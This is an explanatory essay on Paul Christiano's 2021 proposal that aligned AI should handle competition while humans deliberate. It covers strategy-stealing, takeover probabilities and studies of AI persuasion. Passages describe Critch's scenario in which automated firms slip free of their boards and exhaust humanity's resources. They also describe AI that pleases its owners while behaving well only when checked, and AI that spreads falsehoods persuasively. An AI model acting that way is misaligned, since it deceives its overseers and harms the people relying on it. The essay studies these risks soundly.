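# Paul Christiano's "Decoupling deliberation from competition" (2021)

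## What the essay proposes and how it fits Christiano's view of alignment

"Decoupling deliberation from competition" is a short essay that the American AI researcher Paul Christiano published on 25 May 2021. It is about what people should do with AI systems once they know how to build ones that try to do what they are asked. Christiano suggests that such systems should take over competing, by which he means earning money, fighting wars and fending off attacks, while their owners take the time they need to work out what they want.

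Christiano had recently left OpenAI, where he ran the language-model alignment team, and was now at the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that researches how to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. In an interview that December with Daniel Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If it failed completely, he thought, the loss would be close to total.

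He then turned to dangers of the early transition to AI other than misalignment. The one that scared him most was damage to humanity's "deliberative trajectory", his term for the long process by which people clarify what they want and how to live together. A society gets few tries at this, because once it has settled on bad values it is by definition content with them, and no outsider can call for another attempt. He told Filan that if a world with AI and a world without it reached different conclusions about what is good, he would not know which to trust, and both would frighten him.

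### Intent alignment

Christiano begins the essay by describing intent alignment as one step towards the broader goal of decoupling deliberation from competition. He had defined the term in April 2018, calling an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In his example, an assistant believes its operator likes apples and goes out to buy them, but the operator actually prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned despite its mistake. An aligned system might also accidentally build an unaligned one while trying to build another aligned system.

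The definition also doesn't specify which goals are right. An aligned system would try to find out, much as a conscientious human assistant would, but it might fail. To decide whether to ask "apples or oranges?", it would weigh how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise, because neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has a settled meaning for a machine.

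Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked this way of dividing the problem because it put the urgent part under "alignment". In his view, a well-meaning system that lacks competence will make mistakes, but it is much less likely than a hostile one to cause human extinction. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, objected that the division moved problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", including helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He thought that even an AI with the best intentions could be dangerous. It might hand people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them something like a far stronger version of social media addiction, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

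Christiano conceded to Dai that he should not have called the excluded problems "much less urgent" in the 2018 post, because a definition is a bad way to set priorities. He did not think it obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems Dai listed. He wanted to discuss them separately and compare the value of working on each. The 2021 essay is in large part his attempt at that separate discussion, and he credits Dai with inspiring much of its material on persuasion.

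### Pausing and decoupling

By *deliberation* Christiano means thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to and learning from other people, settling disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. *Competition* covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, political campaigning, advertising and war. Competition pushes people to become people who can win a fight, to delegate to whichever sort of AI is available first, and to take up ideologies that spread well. Deliberation pushes them to become who they want to be, to delegate only when they trust an AI's judgement above their own, and to hold views they believe. An ideology can spread because it makes its holders formidable, whether or not it is true.

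People have always had to deliberate and compete at the same time, but Christiano expected AI to make this harder. He thought competition would speed up and grow more complex over the following hundred years as AI systems replaced humans and competed on their behalf. He told Filan that he expected something like one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He also thought that changes which now take decades would come to take a couple of years, and later a couple of months. Human conversation does not speed up to match, so while two communities are working through a disagreement that might take a generation to resolve, events that neither understands could change their circumstances many times.

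Christiano illustrated the remedies with two people, Alice and Bob, who are in conflict and do not yet know what they want. They could *pause* by ceasing to fight until they have worked out their aims and their differences. The pause would also have to cover any economic development that might give either side an advantage later, because if Alice's economy keeps growing during the talks, she will leave them stronger than she entered. Nor would a pause be neutral, since halting competition lowers the value of AI and military strength and so takes power from whoever holds them. Christiano did not want to dismiss the idea, but he thought it uncertain and distant enough that people would need a stopgap.

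As a stopgap, Christiano proposes to *decouple* deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob keep competing but try to arrange for their deliberation to run independently, so that its outcome doesn't depend on how the competition is going. Pausing competition is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

Some decoupling is possible without AI. Alice and Bob can fight now and deliberate after the conflict is over, or leave the deliberation to their descendants. But the conflict will have changed them by then, as thirty years of war would change a general, and it will also have shaped the children they raise.

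Aligned AI could remove this difficulty because Alice and Bob would no longer need to compete themselves. Their AI systems would make money, wage wars and keep them safe. Once Alice and Bob had a clearer idea of what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the influence the systems had gained. This relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that such systems can gain influence as well as any rival's can. In time, humans would contribute so little to the competition that they would lose nothing by withdrawing from it.

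The scheme suits intent alignment rather well. An AI that is trying to help someone can protect her, save on her behalf and wait for instructions while she works out her values. An AI that had to be given the correct values before it was switched on would be no use to her. But Christiano's conclusion also depends on competence, which the 2018 definition deliberately left out, because the systems must be able to protect their owners from the harmful effects of the competition, including the manipulation that worried Dai.

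If AI is misaligned, Alice's best strategy may be to build and empower systems that want to compete, and in the long run they compete with her too. In the worst case, society ends up pursuing whatever goals the most competent AI systems typically have, with little influence from human reflection. In his interview with Filan, Christiano compared this to the position of a very rich man who gives instructions to his subordinates, finds that somehow nothing happens, and never learns whom to hold responsible. He did not picture it, by default, as a war of people against machines.

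This view also explains Christiano's impatience when discussions of alignment turn, as they often do, to what humans really want or how an AI should handle conflicting desires. He grants that these questions are hard and important, but thinks the answers should not depend on which values are easiest to give an AI. Deciding how to act under uncertainty and disagreement is a separate problem from designing the most profitable AI system, but without decoupling, whoever solves the design problem in effect settles the other one too.

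### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before doing anything irreversible. In his version, Christiano thought explosive economic growth and technology near the limit of what is possible were likely within 50 to 100 years, perhaps much sooner. But he expected many of the people then alive to go on living in ways we would recognise.

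The communities Christiano described would want some of what technology offers, such as less hunger, sickness and reason for conflict. Otherwise they would change slowly, and would not rush to make people far more intelligent just because they could. Christiano wanted to stay close to the kind of moral change that people know and trust, in which many people think and talk, gradually refine their norms and raise new generations. His reason was that "we still have a job to do". He did not claim that this is the best life available, and he allowed that the best life might involve incomprehensible changes to the mind. He regarded these communities as the main thread of the human story and thought they would decide what eventually fills the universe, however spectacular the achievements of AI systems elsewhere.

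Christiano thought that humanity would one day hand control to AI systems it had built, but not as soon as this became possible, and only after the systems had stopped seeming crazy. He saw this more as a change than an ending, in which humans might move into a comfortable simulation and carry on.

It is unclear how much time the slow communities would have. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI systems could launch fast spacecraft long before biological humans had finished talking, and that ships sent far enough apart could never confer again. Christiano replied that each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the future's value, by his estimate, and that he expected strong global coordination before anyone colonised space. He was less sure that the coordination would last long enough for biological humans to matter. In the essay he had been imagining ten years or more,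 perhaps a generation, and he conceded that this "might just not be realistic". His best guess, which he did not consider very likely, was that some people would deliberate for years or decades under agreements reached beforehand, at high speed, to keep their slowness from putting them at too great a disadvantage. This admission is awkward, because agreements AI systems made in a hurry would then set the terms for the slower deliberation.

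### The dispute with Andrew Critch

In the spring of 2021, some weeks before the essay appeared, Christiano argued at length with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, about whether competition could ruin a world whose AI systems mostly did what their owners wanted. The argument started over Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several stories of human extinction with no single culprit.

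The main scenario is a "production web". Software companies sell an assistant that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they can run without outside input. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that no court can find harm to consumers, and the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people are sure which it is, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to stop, and they eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

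Critch retold the story with engineers automated before managers. He told it again with banks that automate themselves, whereas in the first version companies bypass the banks. The ending is the same each time. He called this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic because it tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step, just as a group walking to a restaurant will get there no matter who leads. The process here is competitive pressure to produce, and Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down particular systems might not be enough to stop it.

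Christiano asked where an aligned firm would go wrong in this scenario. It too would automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. It would then give the proceeds to its shareholders, who would presumably spend some of them on their own survival. Competition may reward firms for producing without requiring anyone to value production for its own sake. If oxygen were running short, an aligned chief executive would put as much effort into securing oxygen as it had put into building factories, and would tell the board what was happening.

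Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, an automated chief executive starts out checking in regularly with its board. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to manage without them. The executive may well warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board does the same, though each wishes the others would stop. The boards have failed to strike a bargain, but no one has betrayed anyone. Christiano would not call such a system aligned. He thought a central example of what alignment research exists to prevent was a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting ever further from what they want, and that behaves well only when they can check.

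Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much an owner loses by caring about anything besides growth. Critch thought that entities that aim only to acquire more would quickly beat those that valued, say, good relationships between parents and children. Christiano replied that if the world on average saves 99 per cent of its income and one owner saves only 95, her share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. Even that seems too pessimistic. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, her share is multiplied by 10,000^(95/99 − 1), or about 0.69, so she loses less than a third of it. The calculation assumes that property is secure and that consumption is the only handicap. It doesn't account for the time it takes to consult a human being, which is the handicap Critch's boards face.

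Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, took Christiano's side on political grounds. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output, and the AI and computing industries are more concentrated still. The governments of these countries have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and that the governments would have the motive and the means to stop it. Critch was not persuaded. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century, each gradually giving up control over its technology, and roughly a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world.

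Christiano's argument is stronger for the story as Critch first told it, because machines that knowingly use up their owners' oxygen are not trying to do what their owners want. The boards that give up their check-ins are a harder case for him, because there the humans make the fatal choice under pressure from rivals. The essay, written a few weeks later, lists this among the effects of competition, saying that people delegate to whatever AI comes first when they would rather wait for one they trust. Christiano argued that aligned systems need cost very little extra unless alignment turns out to be hard, which was why he worked on making it easier. Critch expected companies to pay for that work anyway, and wanted the next researcher to study how their systems might bargain.

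### The estimates of 2023

Christiano estimated the probability of the wider danger in an April 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'". He wrote it partly because people kept mixing up different questions, and he gave separate odds for AI takeover and the ruin of humanity's future. He put the chance of takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 for systems that humans build and 7 for later ones that those systems build. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future, by whatever route, within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

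| What goes wrong | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid change | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Slightly more than half of the total therefore comes from outcomes other than takeover. The 15 per cent in the third row is closest to the subject of the 2021 essay, because Christiano's examples for it include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. He warned that he gave different numbers on different days, and these figures are not directly comparable with the 10 or 20 per cent from 2021, which measured expected loss of value from alignment failure alone.

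Later in 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano what the world might look like after advanced AI arrives. Christiano said he expected something like a strong world government in the very long run, because war is so costly. But he thought many states and rival economic powers would remain for a long time before then, and he mostly worked on how the world could be reasonably good while war and economic competition continued.

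## Whether AI systems can compete for people without changing what wins

If Alice's AI systems fall behind her rivals', she may have little left to decide by the time she finishes deliberating. The essay's assumption that her systems can keep up comes from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money but not with a factory that can only make paperclips.

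The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make any opening move, pretend to be second and use it herself. The proof doesn't specify what that strategy would be. Likewise, Christiano assumed only that an equally good plan exists, and was not advising anyone to imitate a rival move by move.

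### The 99 groups

In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and humans keep 99 per cent in total. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had given this argument, which depends on the strategy-stealing assumption.

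The premise is most plausible for gathering resources. Christiano wrote that an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. The premise is less plausible for strategies that depend on how many people share the same values. Someone who prefers to work with people who share her values gains more from doing so when there are many such people, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but a minority can't copy it from a majority.

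Humans also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose humans hold 99 units of resources and the AI holds 1, and humans devote a tenth of theirs to long-term influence while the AI devotes everything. The AI's share of that influence then rises from 1 per cent to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. Christiano regarded this as a one-off loss, because the tenth that humans set aside can grow as fast as the AI's holdings. A majority might even recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

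Wei Dai objected that a one-off loss could still be a large part of the universe's potential value, and that people might, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the future. Christiano shared this worry, and was particularly afraid that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. The size of the loss also depends heavily on each side's starting share. If the AI began with 10 per cent instead of 1, the same habits would give it 10/(10 + 9), which is more than half.

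Rohin Shah wondered how the world would reach Christiano's starting point at all. In the scenarios Shah usually worried about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned systems anyway, and those systems end up with most of the resources.

### Where copying fails

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered misalignment the most important. If every clever AI tried to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips but useless to everyone else.

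Even if alignment is solved, people are a liability to the AI systems that serve them. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems people depend on, and an aligned AI may have no equivalent threat to make. The aligned AI also can't treat its owner's survival as optional, because it needs her alive to tell it what she wants. But machines depend on infrastructure that has its own weak points, so the advantage could go the other way. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed. Christiano thought this would work but that most people would hate it, and that it would almost certainly be unnecessary.

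Bargaining can also favour a minority. Suppose that 99 per cent of agents value X and 1 per cent value Y, and that the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. They are risking 1 per cent of the world for a chance at 50, whereas X-agents who made the same threat would be risking 99 per cent to gain at most 1. Christiano had no firm view of how serious this was, but could imagine it being "a big deal". He worried less about recklessness, where people who don't care whether the world survives gain an advantage by using profitable methods that careful people must avoid. It seemed to him much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, though he noted that new technology could change this.

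Two more of the eleven ways the assumption might fail concern persuasion, which Christiano returned to in 2021. He concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on while people study how it might fail. The assumption also lowers the target for alignment research to building an AI that lets people compete as well as an unaligned one would. And a large majority isn't limited to copying a minority's strategy, since it can stop the minority from doing something terrible.

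Readers were less convinced. Twenty-three recorded a probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. The median was 28 per cent, and only four gave a figure above 50. The respondents were forum volunteers, but many had thought about such questions for years.

### Acting for someone who has not decided

Dai also asked what an aligned AI would aim for while it gathered influence. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, Alice's AI has no ultimate goal from which to work out its plans. If it follows her present wishes, it will inherit her mistakes, including any failure to understand a rival's subtler strategies. Christiano answered that he meant something more like a wish for influence that she could use later, and for continued control over it, rather than a wish as narrow as starting a car company.

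A commenter on the 2021 essay raised a similar difficulty. In a strange enough situation, the operator may not know what she intends, and her AI may be unable to infer it. Finding out would take more deliberation, which Christiano wanted to keep separate from competition. Competition also tends to produce strange situations, because opponents look for moves that nobody on the other side has thought about. The commenter expected the human operators to be overwhelmed fairly quickly.

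Christiano had a fuller answer to this sort of problem by the end of the year. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mainly looked for a way to get an AI model to report what it knows, for example that someone has tampered with a camera. In an appendix, they assumed that this problem was solved and asked how honest answers about a person's near future could guide an AI that plans much further ahead. In their method, which they called indirect normativity, the AI takes its goals from a process by which people work out what is good, so nobody has to write down the answer beforehand.

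The process works in short steps. The AI considers actions that would each lead to a different version of Alice tomorrow. In one she has eaten and slept behind a locked door, and in another the door was open and she missed a meal. Alice asks questions about these possible people and picks the one she would most like to decide next, without having to judge the long-run consequences. The AI then predicts whom tomorrow's Alice would pick for the day after, and so on through a long chain. People near the end will have learned enough to hold opinions about the distant future, and the AI takes the action it predicts they would like. At any step Alice can nominate someone else, if she is about to die or knows somebody wiser.

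No AI could predict in any detail what people will think after such a long process, but Christiano and colleagues thought it wouldn't need to. Whatever those people conclude, they will be unhappy to find themselves powerless, so for now the AI can keep them safe, gain flexible influence and wait. If an unaligned AI can work out which plans lead to power, an equally clever aligned one should be able to do the same.

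The AI in the commenter's strange situation therefore needs to know whether Alice will be safe, whether she will still control what it has gained for her, and whether she would trust the person she will be tomorrow. It can know all this without knowing what she ultimately intends. This answers a good part of the objection, but it doesn't help when waiting is impossible. If a rival offers a permanent treaty to divide up the solar system and wants a reply within days, both signing and refusing may close off things Alice would later care about, so her AI can't decide just by following an instruction to stay flexible.

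In the report, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge other weak points in the method. It assumes that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gains influence, and that people reason sensibly at each step. Small errors could add up over the chain. They reply that people already run this risk, since what they do today shapes who they will be tomorrow. An AI might also find it easier to make tomorrow's Alice content with very little than to make money for her. To remove this incentive, they would have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by making people easy to please.

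### Edges that last

A one-off advantage gives a rival a limited share of the future, whereas a rival that keeps growing even slightly faster than everyone else ends up with nearly all of it. If a rival starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest, the others begin with 99 times as much, so it draws level when e^(0.01t) = 99. That takes ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 years, and after another 460 it has 99 per cent. If humans had also spent nine-tenths of their resources at the outset, as in Christiano's example, the rival would draw level in about 230 years. With no difference in growth, it would never draw level. In an economy that AI has greatly accelerated, growth rates might differ by far more than one point, and a ten-point difference would shorten the 460 years to 46.

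"Will values and competition decouple?", an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, proposes one source of such an edge. The author starts from the usual reply to worries about competition, that sensible agents can do whatever wins now and pursue their own values later. This works only if their successors still hold those values, so careful agents have to test each new design before handing over to it, and they hesitate to copy themselves or send out colonies. An agent that would be content for almost any successor to flourish can skip the tests. Competition would then favour agents that care somewhat less about passing on their values exactly, but not agents that don't care at all, because the descendants of those agents would soon have little in common with them.

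The author applied this to the scheme in Christiano's 2021 report, which needs AI systems to stay loyal to human values through a very long series of self-modifications while competing with systems that are less particular about this. On this view the scheme fails, at least in its strongest form. The author was not certain that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely, but gave it a probability of more than 30 per cent.

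One commenter thought that keeping AI systems loyal would take trivial effort, because a civilisation that can take stars apart has the resources to check its successors many times over and has to work out the theory of alignment only once. Christiano replied that alignment gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligence could almost certainly align a human-level mind in five minutes, but perhaps not another superintelligence. If the commenter is right that the problem has to be solved only once, the strategy-stealing assumption roughly holds. If Christiano is right, each generation has to solve it again, and those who take the time to do so fall steadily behind those who don't.

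### Locusts and coordination

In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might lose to values with a lasting competitive advantage, even if aligned AI did all the labour. He assumed that humans would eventually be unable to compete with AI as workers, but this didn't mean that human values had to lose. Parents who hire a guard for their children, for example, supply the values while the guard does the labour.

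Christiano distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In one, all the parties have a reason to want an agreement, though it may be hard to reach. Both sides in an arms race would rather have smaller arsenals, and a race to colonise space may use up resources that everyone would prefer to keep.

The problem is harder when one side has an advantage and does not want to give it up. Carlsmith's example was people with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy would get you to the next one 1 per cent faster. Someone who wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would think this a ridiculous waste and would gladly agree to ban it. But someone with locust-like values has no other use for the galaxy, so others have nothing to offer them in return for accepting a ban.

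Some of his other examples are more ordinary. Liars have options that honest people don't, and agents that never stop to reflect may outcompete those that do, even if the unreflective agents are making mistakes by their own standards. The second example complicates decoupling if AI systems ever have to wait while their owners reflect.

Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would require people to keep locust-like values from arising or growing strong. He found this conclusion frightening because it points towards bans on creating certain minds, limits on growth and space travel, and an authority with the power to enforce them, which might be tyrannical or incompetent. He also admitted that he had made his argument easier by choosing the rival from all possible value systems, including locust-like ones that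 nobody has to create.

A commenter on the talk thought the danger was smaller, because things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever gets somewhere first can probably defend it easily. The commenter put the chance of this at about 80 per cent, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value. That estimate seems optimistic, because it assumes almost no loss wherever defence is easy. If defence is easy, arriving first matters a great deal, and people who are still deliberating may arrive late. The commenter raised the race to launch probes as a separate worry. Christiano's very low estimate of the loss from delay is reassuring only if nobody else sets out in the meantime.

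Closer to home, Christiano's point about majorities helps, because the other 99 per cent in the illustration above would have centuries to notice the faster-growing rival and tax or restrain it. But they would have to agree to do so, and they would then be limiting competition as well as decoupling deliberation from it. The more lasting advantages there are, the closer this comes to the pause that decoupling was meant to replace.

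### Agents of unequal ability

Christiano's 99 groups keep their share only if each competes as well as the AI does, so they must also compete about as well as one another. Experiments have begun to show what happens when people's agents differ in ability.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real possessions on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave them each a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one led to actual exchanges. In two versions, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

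In the mixed runs, people with Opus each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

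People with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that would often occur by chance.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found large gaps among older models. They had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and property at real retail prices. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budget sizes. The choice of seller mattered much more than the choice of buyer. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was buying, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was selling, changing the buyer made a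 difference of only 2.6 points. In a further test of six sizes of one model, the larger versions tended to get better deals in both roles.

Losing a few dollars on a bicycle matters far less than losing control of the future, but the person with the weaker agent is at a disadvantage in every trade for as long as the gap between the agents lasts. The fairness ratings are more troubling for Christiano's scheme, because indirect normativity relies on tomorrow's Alice to notice when things are going badly. Anthropic's employees didn't notice the disadvantage even after seeing the results of all four markets. To notice it, Alice would have to think to ask what a stronger agent would have got for her.

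*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies that others have suggested, but presents neither as likely to come easily. One is a basic agent service for everybody, which would bring the weakest agents closer to the rest. The other is a system of credentials, so that people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. Owners of the strongest agents have little reason to accept credentials, since they would lose their easiest customers.

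## How persuasion and unequal power bring competition into deliberation

Alice's AI systems can earn money and fight wars without her, but she can't have them talk to Bob for her if she wants to learn from him. People need to talk to reconcile conflicting wishes and decide what they want together. Bob has had experiences Alice hasn't, and if he takes a view seriously, he may have found better arguments for it than she would. Christiano also thought that contact with other people helps keep us sane.

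In the same conversations, Bob can choose what to leave out, mislead Alice and play on her fears. If being cleverer than Alice makes this easier, he has a reason to become cleverer quickly, and so does she, if only to defend herself. Both may have wanted to change slowly, but each now has a motive to rely on an AI they don't yet trust. Larger communities have more to fight over, such as access to people's attention and loopholes in the group's rules.

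Christiano had described two versions of this danger in 2019, among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Suppose an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants". An enemy could redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants, without having to kill him or tamper with the AI. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano thought people would find this much harder to bear than keeping physically away from dangerous things.

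The other version is that some values may be easier to spread than others. For example, it might be easier to convince people that they should make the universe as complex as possible than to convince them of something subtler. People with the simple ideology could then gain influence by persuasion, while people with subtler values couldn't do the same. Christiano thought this version was more important because it matters even before AI is powerful. He had mixed feelings about it, since arguments he never chose to hear had shaped his own views too. But if someone could search by brute force for an argument that made people want a more complex universe, he wouldn't conclude that it was probably fine for those people to act on the argument.

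### Separation, agreements and reunion

Christiano wrote that intent alignment does not address this problem, because an AI that does what Bob wants will help Bob manipulate Alice if Bob wants to. He also wrote that he wasn't sure there was any clean answer.

One remedy is for Alice and Bob to reflect separately, perhaps for a very long time. They could still trade, but they couldn't really learn from each other, so they would lose much of the benefit of talking.

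People could instead agree not to race ahead and not to use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such norms, or it could divide into communities with their own agreements. Christiano thought people might want to do this fairly early if they began to suspect someone of manipulating the social contract to gain power. They would have to decide what counts as manipulation and find a way to detect it. Wei Dai said that almost nobody was working on this, though in a sane civilisation a great many people already would be.

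If Alice and Bob separate, they may find it hard to come back together. Either may have decided in the meantime to treat the other as an enemy, and Christiano thought it might then be very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology was close to its limits. They might share details of what had happened while they were apart, or each might join a new community, built for the purpose, whose origins the other could trust. He called these approaches exotic. Sharing histories works only if Bob can't forge his, and reading it exposes Alice to whatever he has put in it.

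A commenter on the essay worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation altogether. If Alice can't tell whether Bob, or Bob's AI, is arguing in good faith, she is safest ignoring him. Small groups whose members trust one another could still think well together, but outsiders wouldn't believe their findings. Christiano agreed that the line between deliberation and competition isn't crisp for groups.

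### How well AI persuades

In 2021 this was mostly speculation. Researchers have since run large controlled experiments on how far a conversation with an AI changes people's minds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which were told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods could move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed to begin with.

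The model was more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to the listener's morals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Bob may therefore be able to manipulate Alice without being rich.

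Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned more the better they did. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

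The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, at about 50 words every minute and a half. Normally it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Alice and Bob could write a similar speed limit into an agreement, and it would be far easier to check than a ban on manipulation. But it would only bring the AI down to the level of a coached debating champion, and the coached debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points.

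The effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. In the 2025 experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI had also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers had, but that effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

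This is reassuring if Paul's enemy has only one chance to talk to him and Paul has time to reconsider, but less so if Paul can do something irreversible before he reconsiders. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on people's actions were uncorrelated with the effects on their beliefs, so opinion surveys may be a poor guide to what someone will sign.

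### Whether the truth has an advantage

Powerful persuasion might do deliberation more good than harm if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI persuasion favors the truth in this way with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. Participants thought the AI that promoted the theory was more informative and collaborative than the one that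 argued against it.

When the AI was told to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed almost as large, at 11 points. After a second AI conversation that went through the false claims and rebutted them, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. An AI adviser could do much the same for Alice if it knew what Bob had told her and she listened to it afterwards.

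She would probably need one, because people are bad at spotting false claims for themselves. In the debating experiments, how strongly listeners felt that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Accuracy also tends to fall when developers and users aim for persuasion. In the 2025 study, 16 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate in the average condition and about 30 per cent in the most persuasive ones. The falsehoods appear to be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model the researchers told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

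An easier defence is to warn people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that people can prompt an AI to manipulate and that it may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their political views by about half. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference, and their belief still fell by 9 points. Perhaps warnings protect people better on political questions, where both sides have reasonable arguments, than on questions of fact. Or perhaps hearing that an AI may be one-sided matters more than hearing that it is trying to persuade you. Alice would like a warning that weakens Bob's bad arguments and spares his good ones, but neither experiment tested whether its warning did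 this.

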